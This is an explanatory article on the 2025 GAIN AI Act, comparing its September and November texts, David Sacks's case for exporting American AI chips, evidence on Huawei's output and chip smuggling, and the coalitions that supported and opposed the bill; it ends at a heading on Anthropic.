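# David Sacks, the GAIN AI Act and the case for exporting American AI chips

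## What would the GAIN AI Act have required?

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, proposed in the US Congress in 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, worked to keep it out of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Members often attach unrelated measures to that bill because it nearly always passes. The Senate included the measure in the defence bill it passed in October 2025, but negotiators from the two chambers left it out of their final agreement, MeriTalk reported.

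Sacks, a venture capitalist, had influence as an adviser to the president and through lobbying, but the Commerce Department decides on export licences and he had no vote in Congress. According to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), he was urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure by late September. He wanted other countries to build on American chips rather than those of Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

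### The chips and the rules before the bill

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications, so developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Two important measures of a chip are how many calculations it performs per second and how fast it moves data to and from memory. Memory speed often limits how quickly a finished model can answer users.

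An export licence is the Commerce Department's permission to sell a controlled product to a given foreign buyer. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and widened the controls over the following years. The last and broadest was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers. A small group of close allies kept easy access, most other countries faced tight limits, and China and Russia faced a ban. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argued in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that the new bill would bring back key features of the rule. Whether that is fair depends a good deal on the version of the bill.

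Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under the limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it needed a licence for the H20 too, which stopped the sales. That summer the administration reversed itself, and Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China in return for licences. The news site Transformer, in *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, described the bill as an attempt to deal with this reversal.

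### Which chips and which countries

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, filed a full text on 2 September 2025 as an amendment to S. 2296, the Senate's defence bill. It appears in the Congressional Record as the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). A chip counted as "advanced" if it met any one of these tests:

- a total processing performance of at least 2,400, with a performance density of at least 1.6;
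- a total processing performance of at least 1,600, with a performance density of at least 3.2;
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, or interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips) of at least 1,100, or a sum of the two of at least 1,700.

Total processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just below the threshold of 2,400. Its performance density is about 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. But its memory bandwidth is around 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the threshold, so the bill would have covered the H20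 on bandwidth alone. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) also gives memory bandwidth as the reason the H20 fell under the bill.

The bill's licence requirement covered more countries than its duty to put Americans first. Sellers would have needed a licence for sales almost everywhere except to countries on three Commerce Department lists, made up largely of allies and partners. The duty to put Americans first applied only to sales to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and to "countries of concern", which this text unusually defined as countries that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility tied to an embargoed country. A sale to Indonesia, for example, would have needed a licence, but the seller would not have had to offer the chips to Americans first unless the Director judged that Indonesia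 was hosting, or intended to host, such a facility.

The Banks-Warren text opened with a statement that US policy should be to deny licences for the most powerful chips, those scoring 4,800 or more. The statement was headed "sense of Congress", which means it recorded an opinion and was not binding. Tom's Hardware took it for a worldwide ban on exporting such chips, but no operative clause contained one.

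### What the seller had to certify

The bill's central provision was a right of first refusal, which lets a buyer take goods before the seller may sell them to someone else. Under the September text, a chipmaker that decided to sell to a buyer in an embargoed country or a country of concern would have had to publicly post the price, quantity and other terms of the deal on a portal set up by the Commerce Department. Americans would then have had at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms, and the seller would have had to prefer them to the foreign buyer. Small buyers could have combined their requests to match the full quantity on offer, so a few universities and startups could together have taken a whole Chinese order.

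Making the offer was not enough. The seller also had to certify that:

- it had no backlog of American requests for the chip or a comparable one;
- it could not foresee the export causing such a backlog, or reducing the production capacity available to Americans;
- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

The Commerce Department would have had to deny any licence application that lacked the certification. The Act did not require it to approve properly certified applications, so it could still have refused them on ordinary national security grounds.

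### How the text changed from September to November

The Senate voted not on the Banks-Warren amendment but on a version of the measure that Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, had put into his substitute for the whole defence bill. Wicker submitted the substitute on 2 September and formally proposed it on 4 September, and the Senate agreed to it, "as modified", on 9 October, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 3748 to Senate Bill 2296* (2025). The defence bill passed the same day by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

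The version that passed also required a certification that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyers' home market, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *“America First” for AI Chips*. That is much harder to vouch for than an order book, because it concerns what a customer will do after delivery. Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, had offered a close copy of the Banks-Warren text in the House, also titled *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). Baker Botts noted that Moolenaar's bill never got a floor vote, so only one chamber's defence bill carried the measure into the final negotiations.

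Supporters changed how they described the bill. When the draft came out in early September, Chris MacKenzie, in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that sellers would have to serve American customers before selling "abroad". After the October vote, MacKenzie wrote "countries of concern" instead, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. This alone doesn't show that the Senate had narrowed the text in between. Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) had already described Wicker's proposal of 4 September as giving Americans priority over China and other "countries of concern", and a letter to senators from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) on 9 September referred to rival nations "like China".

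Later standalone bills clearly narrowed the proposal. Moolenaar's draft of 29 October, the second *GAIN AI Act of 2025* from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), reduced its scope. On 6 November, Banks, Warren and four more senators from both parties introduced S. 3150, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). The two Banks-Warren texts, nine weeks apart, differ on nearly every point the industry had complained about.

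| | Text of 2 September 2025 | Text of 6 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence needed for | Sales to most countries outside three lists of allies and partners | Sales to entities located in a country of concern, or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there |
| "Country of concern" | A host, or intending host, of a facility tied to an embargoed country | A country on the Commerce Department's arms-embargo or terrorism and embargo lists, plus Hong Kong and Macau |
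| Chips | Any chip above the thresholds | Only chips designed or marketed for data centres |
| Notice to Americans | Price, quantity and other terms of the deal | A public chance to inquire, with no duty to publish prices, customers, contract terms or delivery dates |
| Backlog | No definition | A documented American order that the seller cannot fill within standard lead times |
| Foresight | No time limit | What the seller can reasonably foresee over the next 12 months |
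| "Trusted" American firms | No exemption | Exempt from certain existing licence rules |

John Neuffer (2025), head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, had made most of those complaints in a letter to congressional leaders on 5 September about Wicker's substitute and a House amendment. Neuffer wrote that the measure would extend restrictions to more than 140 new countries, cover chips for gaming consoles, force companies to publish confidential prices, and let any American halt an export merely by signalling interest. These objections were much weaker against the November bill. It covered about two dozen countries, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), so the figure of 140 applies only to the earlier text. The new bill also excluded console chips, let companies keep prices private, and required an American who asked for chips to take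 "material steps" to buy them within 15 business days. It dropped the condition about competing with Americans abroad.

Some objections still applied after the rewrite. Brookings pointed out that a company could honestly foresee no shortage, and officials could decide a year later that it should have foreseen one. The meaning of a "standard" delivery time was also open to dispute, particularly since chip designers depend on outside factories. Only the Senate bill protected commercial secrets. Moolenaar's October draft let the Commerce Department decide what sellers had to disclose.

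The exemption for trusted firms would have loosened existing rules. An American company with that status could have sent chips to countries outside the list of concern without applying for certain licences, provided it kept ownership and control of them once they were running. A cloud provider could have equipped its own data centre in the Gulf this way. To qualify, a company had to guard against theft and diversion, pass yearly audits or attestations, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and be no more than 10 per cent owned by entities based in countries of concern. The comparison with the Diffusion Rule is therefore weaker for the November text than for the September one, because the November text would have made some sales easier while putting new burdens on sales to China and a short list of other countries.

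### An invented order for 10,000 H20s

If the November text were law and a Chinese internet company ordered 10,000 H20s from Nvidia, Nvidia would need a licence, because the chip is above the bandwidth threshold, Nvidia markets it for data centres, and the buyer has its headquarters in China. Nvidia would need one even if the chips were going to the company's data centre in Malaysia, because the requirement depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the buyer is.

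Nvidia posts a public notice, which under the September text would have had to include the price the Chinese company had agreed to pay. On the tenth business day, a cloud startup in Texas asks for 4,000 of the chips, since it can request only part of the order. It then has 15 business days to take material steps towards the purchase. The Commerce Department would have had to define those steps, but signing a contract or paying a deposit would probably count. If the startup follows through, it gets 4,000 chips and 6,000 are left for the Chinese buyer. If it does not, Nvidia may be able to sell all 10,000 to the Chinese buyer, on conditions that the department sets. If the startup had waited until the last day of the notice, the two periods together would have taken six weeks.

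If the startup buys, Nvidia must then certify the rest of the sale. It has to withdraw any discount it promised the Chinese company but does not give Americans. Now suppose a university in Ohio placed a purchase order months ago for 200 comparable chips, made by much the same production process, and delivery is well past the usual lead time. The bill defines this as a backlog, so Nvidia cannot certify the sale and the Commerce Department must refuse the licence for all 6,000 chips.

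The backlog clause is the strictest part of the bill, though short summaries tend to leave it out. Transformer was right that the bill was not an export ban, since chips that Americans did not want could still go abroad. But in a shortage the clause would have come close to one, because a single overdue order could block an export of any size. The right of first refusal would have held back only as many chips as Americans asked for. Much would also have depended on which chips the department treated as "comparable". Nvidia said, in a statement that Tom's Hardware quoted, that selling the H20 had "no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products".

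If the Ohio order shipped on time, and nothing Nvidia knows or has told its investors points to a shortage in the next 12 months, Nvidia can sign the certification and apply for a licence for 6,000 H20s. The department weighs the sale under its ordinary export rules and can still deny the licence.

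## Why did Sacks want American chips sold abroad, and does his argument hold?

Sacks made his case most fully in a Bloomberg Television interview on 6 October 2025, responding to critics who thought he was soft on Beijing. He called himself a "China hawk" who wanted the United States to win the AI race, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

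Sacks argued by analogy with software companies, which compete to attract the most developers and apps because the biggest ecosystem wins. He therefore wanted as many users as possible for the American AI stack, meaning American chips, cloud services, models and applications. He argued that a country that cannot buy the American stack will buy the Chinese one instead, and he thought the Biden administration had pushed the Gulf states towards China in this way. He measured success by global market share. In his view, the United States would have won if its stack had, say, 80 per cent of the world market in five years, and lost if Huawei's chips and the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had that share. He said it had already lost in 5G mobile networks.

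Sacks was sure that American companies should sell freely to allies and the Gulf states. Inside Trade's *White House adviser* (2025) reported that he wrote on X on 18 September that they must be allowed to sell the stack abroad, "albeit with security requirements". He was more tentative about China. Lowe's *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that he told CNBC on 15 July that the United States should not sell China its best chips, but that he called the H20 "deprecated" and wanted to take market share from Huawei. In October he called exports to China a very complicated question with arguments on both sides. He thought selling the newest chips would help China too much, but selling nothing would speed up its effort to do without American technology.

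The GAIN AI Act mostly concerned sales to China, which Sacks was less sure about than sales to friendly countries. He could fairly object that the wide licence requirement in the September text would burden friendly buyers, but the November text dropped that requirement. Under the November bill, an Emirati company equipping a data centre in Abu Dhabi would have faced no new hurdle, so to oppose that version Sacks had to rely on his argument for selling to China.

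The standard of "older chips but not the best" also changes over time. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of the H200. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, said in the Council on Foreign Relations briefing *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* that it was six times better than the best chip then available to China. The H200 still counted as an older chip because Nvidia had moved on to Blackwell. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had shipped the first systems of its next generation, Vera Rubin, so Blackwell is becoming an older chip too. A rule that restricts only the newest generation gets looser every time Nvidia releases a new one, whether or not Chinese chips have improved.

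### Can anyone measure market share?

Sriram Krishnan, who worked under Sacks as the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, used the same measure, saying "the metric is market share." He suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* said this is hard to do, particularly for use of the Chinese stack, and called the measure aspirational.

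Even with complete data, the American market share would depend on which layer of the stack is counted. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Measured by chips, this is all American market share, but if Alibaba used the servers to train and run its own models, it is all Chinese when measured by models. Chip sales to China produce this mixed case, which Sacks's two outcomes, 80 per cent American or 80 per cent Chinese, leave out.

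McGuire agreed with Sacks that American technology should spread as widely as possible, but he counted only American chips in American clouds running American models as the American stack. In his view, chips sold to Alibaba's cloud to run DeepSeek's models help a rival stack compete. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar objection at the event where Krishnan spoke, arguing that even older American chips can improve Chinese models, and that better Chinese models take market share from American ones. Krishnan replied that the exports take revenue from companies such as Huawei and so slow their technical progress.

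I think these two effects oppose each other, and which is larger depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or chips.

### How many chips could Huawei make?

Forecasts from autumn 2025 suggest that Huawei was short of chips. The Commerce Department put its 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output to 600,000 in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire compared these numbers with Nvidia's output of about 5 million chips in 2025, each perhaps five or six times better. On those figures, Nvidia produced roughly 80 to 150 times as much computing power as Huawei. McGuire thought the estimates were uncertain enough that the true ratio could be as low as ten.

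McGuire expected the gap to widen. He estimated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027. Even if 30 per cent of them came off the production line working and 75 per cent of those survived packaging, that would take 11 million silicon wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, processes about 17 million a year for all its customers. McGuire had worked on the export controls and had reason to want them to look successful, but he took his figures for chip quality from Huawei's published plans.

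Memory may be a tighter limit than wafers. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data as fast as they can process it, and Huawei was relying on a stockpile of foreign memory, mainly from Samsung, that it had built up before US controls took effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce enough in 2026 for at most 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda*. Huawei was meanwhile promising a single computing cluster with more than 520,000 chips of a newer type.

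These forecasts are hard to check directly because it is uncertain how many chips Huawei made in 2026, but prices offer some indirect evidence. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Huawei could supply enough good substitutes.

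This weakens Krishnan's reply to Amodei. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an extra Nvidia sale in China takes little revenue from Huawei, though it might force Huawei to lower its prices. This also weakens Sacks's claim that a country refused American chips will turn to Chinese ones, since China can supply them only if it has chips to spare. McGuire said in December 2025 that China was not exporting its full stack, and Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, cited a deal for about 100 chips in Malaysia as an example of exports being much smaller than the headlines suggested. Schneider also rejected the comparison with telecoms, because Huawei's Western rivals in that industry were struggling, while Nvidia has much of the world's capital behind it.

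Sacks was looking five years ahead, and Huawei could have chips to export by 2030. But if the United States had refused to sell chips to a Gulf state in 2025, that state would have had trouble filling a large data centre with Huawei chips.

### Would China stay dependent?

Sacks's case for selling older chips assumes that Chinese companies will keep using them and put less effort into replacements. But in September 2025, two months after the administration said it would let H20 sales resume, Chinese authorities told the country's technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, Axios reported. Sacks concluded that "China is not desperate for our chips." SemiAnalysis had speculated that Beijing was feigning indifference to get a more powerful chip. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, found this plausible and thought Sacks had fallen for a bluff.

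Three months later, the United States offered the much stronger H200, and Beijing blocked most purchases of that chip too, which would be surprising if it had been bluffing. The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited quantities for training models, with total approvals of perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted the companies to favor Chinese processors for running finished models. China was thus buying American chips for the work its own chips did worst and reserving the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

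Nvidia's accounts show how little it sold under the licences:

| Nvidia's quarter | Data-centre revenue | Licensed sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | $89 billion | H200 sales below 1 per cent, so under $0.9 billion |
| August to October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, or 2.2 per cent |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Not yet reported | None in the company's forecast |

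The figures for the earlier quarter come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). In November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping China its licensed Hopper chips, a family that includes the H200. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

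Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval. That is enough for 75,000 eight-chip servers, which would be worth more than $20 billion even at the previous year's price of roughly 2 million yuan each. Nvidia reported at most $3.3 billion of licensed sales over the two quarters, so either it had not yet booked most of those chips as sales or the count is too high. Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 had reached the mainland by November 2026.

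Chinese companies themselves still wanted Nvidia's products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion. The card is a weaker product that complies with the export rules. If Nvidia delivers the orders, its sales to China will be many times larger than the H200 figures suggest. These orders are the best evidence for Sacks's view that weaker American chips can keep Chinese customers. But Beijing can ration the imports, so the customers do not decide how dependent China becomes on American chips.

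Several speakers at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing had expected this. Jessica Brandt said that Beijing had committed to self-sufficiency long ago, for strategic rather than economic reasons, and that neither selling nor renting chips would change this. She preferred renting because an American cloud company can cut off a customer at any time but can't take back a chip that has been sold. Michael Horowitz said that attempts to flood the Chinese market and drive out domestic investment had failed in every other product category for decades. Nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without any American chips, so Sacks may be right that a complete ban would have sped it up. But in the H200 episode, offering better chips did not persuade Beijing to relax its push for self-sufficiency.

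### The smuggling evidence

In June 2025 Sacks dismissed the fear that foreign buyers would pass chips on to China. He said the chips sat in server racks that were eight feet tall and weighed two tons, and that it was easy to check they were where they should be.

That same month Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list, McGuire wrote in Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), though Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company late that year, it found about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even if Nvidia's later count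 is right, it was not easy to check where the chips were.

Other cases have reached the courts. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company in that case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would take over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, an official Nvidia cloud partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. The largest figure has weaker support and comes from two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. They said she helped arrange shipments that took about 240,000 banned chips into China, which would be six times Grunewald's estimate of the H200s that entered legally.

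Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and no relation to Alice Huang, had long maintained that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged it. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he denied Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips and said it had found no proof against Megaspeed, which the Justice Department is also investigating. McGuire noted that Huang did not tell senators how many chips had been smuggled, so the scale is still in dispute.

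Chinese companies can also use the chips without moving them. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were working remotely on advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Much of that was legal, because the rules generally allowed non-Chinese companies to rent their chips to Chinese customers until the administration restricted the practice in November 2026.

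This evidence counts most against the part of Sacks's argument that he was surest of. Free sales to friendly countries keep the best chips from China only if the "security requirements" in his X post work, and they often seem to have failed in Southeast Asia. The evidence gives less support to the GAIN AI Act, because Megaspeed was on paper a Singaporean company and might well have escaped the November text as it escaped the existing rules.

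It is unclear whether Sacks has changed his mind about smuggling or dependence since the new evidence came out. He had reason to doubt the dependence argument as early as September 2025, when he wrote that China was not desperate for American chips, but he still made that argument on television in October.

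## Who supported the bill, who opposed it, and what did they argue?

Senators from both parties backed the GAIN AI Act. Besides Banks and Warren, the sponsors of the November bill were the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill*. The bill's main opponents were the Republican White House and the chip industry.

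The sponsors had different reasons for supporting the bill. Banks called it an "America First amendment" and wanted to keep American chips away from an enemy. Bloomberg's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) described that framing as an attempt to appeal to the Trump administration. In *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren talked about small businesses and startups that had to wait behind China's technology giants for chips.

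### The two coalitions

Outside Congress, the campaign for the bill began with Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass, which wrote jointly to Senate leaders on 9 September 2025. The first group is led by Brad Carson, a former undersecretary of the Army, and the second is a conservative economic think tank founded by Oren Cass. A second letter followed in the week that Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping. According to MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, its signers included the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger and Chris McGuire. McGuire, who estimated how many chips Huawei could make, was therefore campaigning for the bill as well as analysing the market. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also backed the bill and had Banks on his podcast to promote it.

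Nvidia had the most to lose. The New York Times (2025) reported on 9 September that the company could make up to $50 billion from selling AI chips to China over the next year. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents the companies that would have had to certify their exports. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, objected on principle to officials deciding who gets chips first. Howell's article for CSIS and the Brookings commentary made the more detailed policy arguments.

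The companies that buy chips mostly kept quiet at first. Transformer found that, as of October, none of the leading AI developers had made a formal public statement on the bill. MacKenzie told the site that a company wanting Nvidia's chips would not want to speak out, because "they can move you to the back of the line."

In November the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft were backing an effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China. Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China* and Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025) both covered the report. Trump had not yet taken a position, although Sacks had been lobbying senators since September.

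| Company | Position | Basis | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against | Its own public statements | Sales to China |
| Microsoft | For | Public endorsement | Buys chips; could use the exemption for trusted firms |
| Amazon | For | Press report that officials at its cloud unit told Senate staff privately | Same as Microsoft |
| Anthropic | For | Press report; Amodei supported export controls in public | Competes with Chinese developers |
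| Meta and Google | None | Press report | Both buy chips |

Anthropic could also afford to annoy Nvidia more than most developers could, since it uses AI chips from Amazon and Google.

### Did sales to China delay American orders?

The bill's supporters said Nvidia had too few chips to meet demand, so each one sold to China made a buyer in the United States wait longer. Their main evidence was Jensen Huang's remark on an earnings call on 27 August 2025 that "everything's sold out," including the H100 and H200. Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted it in the September letter. Transformer's fuller quotation begins "the buzz is" and goes on to mention startups scrambling for capacity, so Huang may have been repeating market talk about rented computing. Nvidia later distinguished chip sales from cloud rentals. A cloud company can run out of H100s to rent while Nvidia can still fill orders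 for new ones.

The letter had better evidence than Huang's remark. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked about 12 months ahead in late 2024, and some analysts expected advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, to remain a bottleneck through 2028. But the letter did not name any American buyer whose order had arrived late because of a sale to China. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, thought waits of several months might be normal for such advanced products. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the administration's plans over the next couple of years.

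Nvidia also made the narrower claim that selling H20s did not affect its supply of other products. Gregory Allen, an adviser at CSIS, disagreed. He told Transformer that for every chip TSMC had made for Nvidia since 2022, there were "many more customers willing to buy them." Any chip sold to China would therefore have been unavailable to a customer elsewhere, most likely in the United States. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, said the H20 had the same components as Nvidia's better chips and came from the same factories, so Nvidia could make more Blackwells instead.

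Allen and McGrail have the better argument about chips that have not been made yet, because making an H20 uses high-bandwidth memory and time on a packaging line, and both were scarce. Nvidia's claim is more plausible for any H20s it had already made when the government stopped the sales in April 2025, because nobody can turn a finished H20 into a Blackwell.

From May to October 2026, Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to less than 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Even if every one of those chips had displaced an American order, the effect on waiting times would have been small. But sales were low because Beijing restricted them, and they could have been much higher. According to the legal site Lawfare, the administration's export rule, which predates these sales, allowed shipments of each chip to China of up to half its US sales.

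The largest American buyers lacked electricity more than chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, quoted by Brookings, said on 30 October that "maybe the bottleneck is power," though chips might become the bottleneck at some point. A day earlier, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had said that the company had been short of space or power rather than processors. Two weeks later, the Journal reported that both companies supported the bill.

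Companies like Amazon and Microsoft probably had another reason for supporting the bill, since they stood to gain from its exemption for trusted firms. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that they had welcomed the changes to the bill. Startups and universities, by contrast, order in small quantities and have little influence with suppliers, so they could be waiting for chips while Microsoft waits for a power connection.

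### Prices, research money and Chinese suppliers

A right of first refusal can affect a negotiation even if nobody uses it. Under the bill, a Chinese company could have spent weeks agreeing a deal with Nvidia and then lost the chips to an American buyer. Brookings argued that buyers who knew this would offer less, and that Nvidia's foreign competitors could exploit what the public notices revealed about its deals. The November text reduced the second problem by letting companies keep prices and customers' names private, but the first remained. How much less a Chinese buyer could have offered would have depended on its alternatives, and Huawei had few chips to spare.

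Opponents also worried about research budgets. Americans for Prosperity's *GAIN or Lose act?* explains that foreign sales help pay for the next generation of chips, because designing a chip costs billions of dollars and each extra copy costs comparatively little. Howell made a similar argument for CSIS and added that chipmakers would lose foreign capital and research partners.

The supporters had a good answer to this. They wrote in the September letter that if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could easily serve its American customers and export the rest. If chips were scarce, as Allen believed, Nvidia could sell the same chips to Americans and lose little or no revenue. Opponents who said both that there was no shortage and that the bill would be very costly had to explain where the cost came from.

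Opponents could point to the backlog clause, under which one overdue order could have blocked an export of H20s that no American had asked for. Nvidia would then have lost the sale in China without gaining one at home. Supporters could reply that Nvidia should use its factory capacity for chips Americans do want, but that reply doesn't apply to chips it has already made.

Sacks called excessive bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei," and Howell thought the licensing process could slow deliveries to American customers as well as foreign ones. The September letter did not address this objection. Howell also called the bill protectionism, because it would ration weaker chips that the government otherwise allowed China to buy. Carson openly defended the bill on economic as well as security grounds and said the easy solution was to "sell the chips to U.S. labs first."

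The last objection was that restrictions push China to develop its own suppliers. Americans for Prosperity cited research estimating that patenting in related technologies rose by 65.1 per cent when export controls hit firms in the targeted country. This is evidence that controls encourage research, but it is less useful for predicting how soon Chinese firms could replace Nvidia, because Huawei's output also depended on memory and manufacturing capacity.

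### Who used the word "doomer"?

The New York Times reported in September 2025 that Nvidia was portraying the bill as left-wing paranoia and using the word "doomer" against it, which shocked the Republicans who supported it. "Doomer" is a dismissive word for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Nvidia also compared the bill to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it said was based on "doomer science fiction."

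Sacks had applied the idea to supporters of chip controls before the bill existed. At the end of May 2025, in the episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside* of his podcast All-In, he discussed the former Biden officials who had written the Diffusion Rule and were now presenting themselves as China hawks. He called this "a convenient rebranding" and said the policy "was driven by this EA ideology, this doomerism." EA stands for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with some members who work on preventing disasters caused by AI. In June he wrote on X that many of the "Doomers" were "trying to rebrand as 'China Hawks.'"

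Sacks does not appear to have used the word "doomer" about the GAIN AI Act. In his best-known use of it, a November 2025 post about a "Doomer Industrial Complex," he argued that wealthy donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

On the podcast, Sacks based much of his case on connections between people. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funded Open Philanthropy, which gave money to many AI safety groups. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped set it up, was married to Dario Amodei's sister, one of Anthropic's co-founders. Anthropic had also hired Tarun Chhabra, whom Sacks described as probably the most powerful AI official on Biden's staff. These ties show that the people knew one another, but are weak evidence that their concern about China was insincere.

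*In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a long rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, rejects the claim of a rebranding and says the Diffusion Rule was mainly meant to hold back China, which would help the United States win the race and give it time to look for a solution to existential risk. Sacks was therefore right that some people support chip controls partly because they fear AI. But people can fear both AI and China, as Sacks did. In the same episode he said there was "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control, though he thought a Chinese victory in the AI race was much more likely.

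The label does not fit Banks. In March 2026 he described the AI race as part of a second cold war and said "we can't let China win it," according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). It fits some of his allies better. McGrail's group is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Bannon is not left-wing, but he wanted AI companies to pause their pursuit of superintelligence until people understood the risks better, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

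Whatever its backers feared, the bill was poorly suited to slowing AI down, because it would have given priority in buying the chips to American developers, who were building the most advanced models.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

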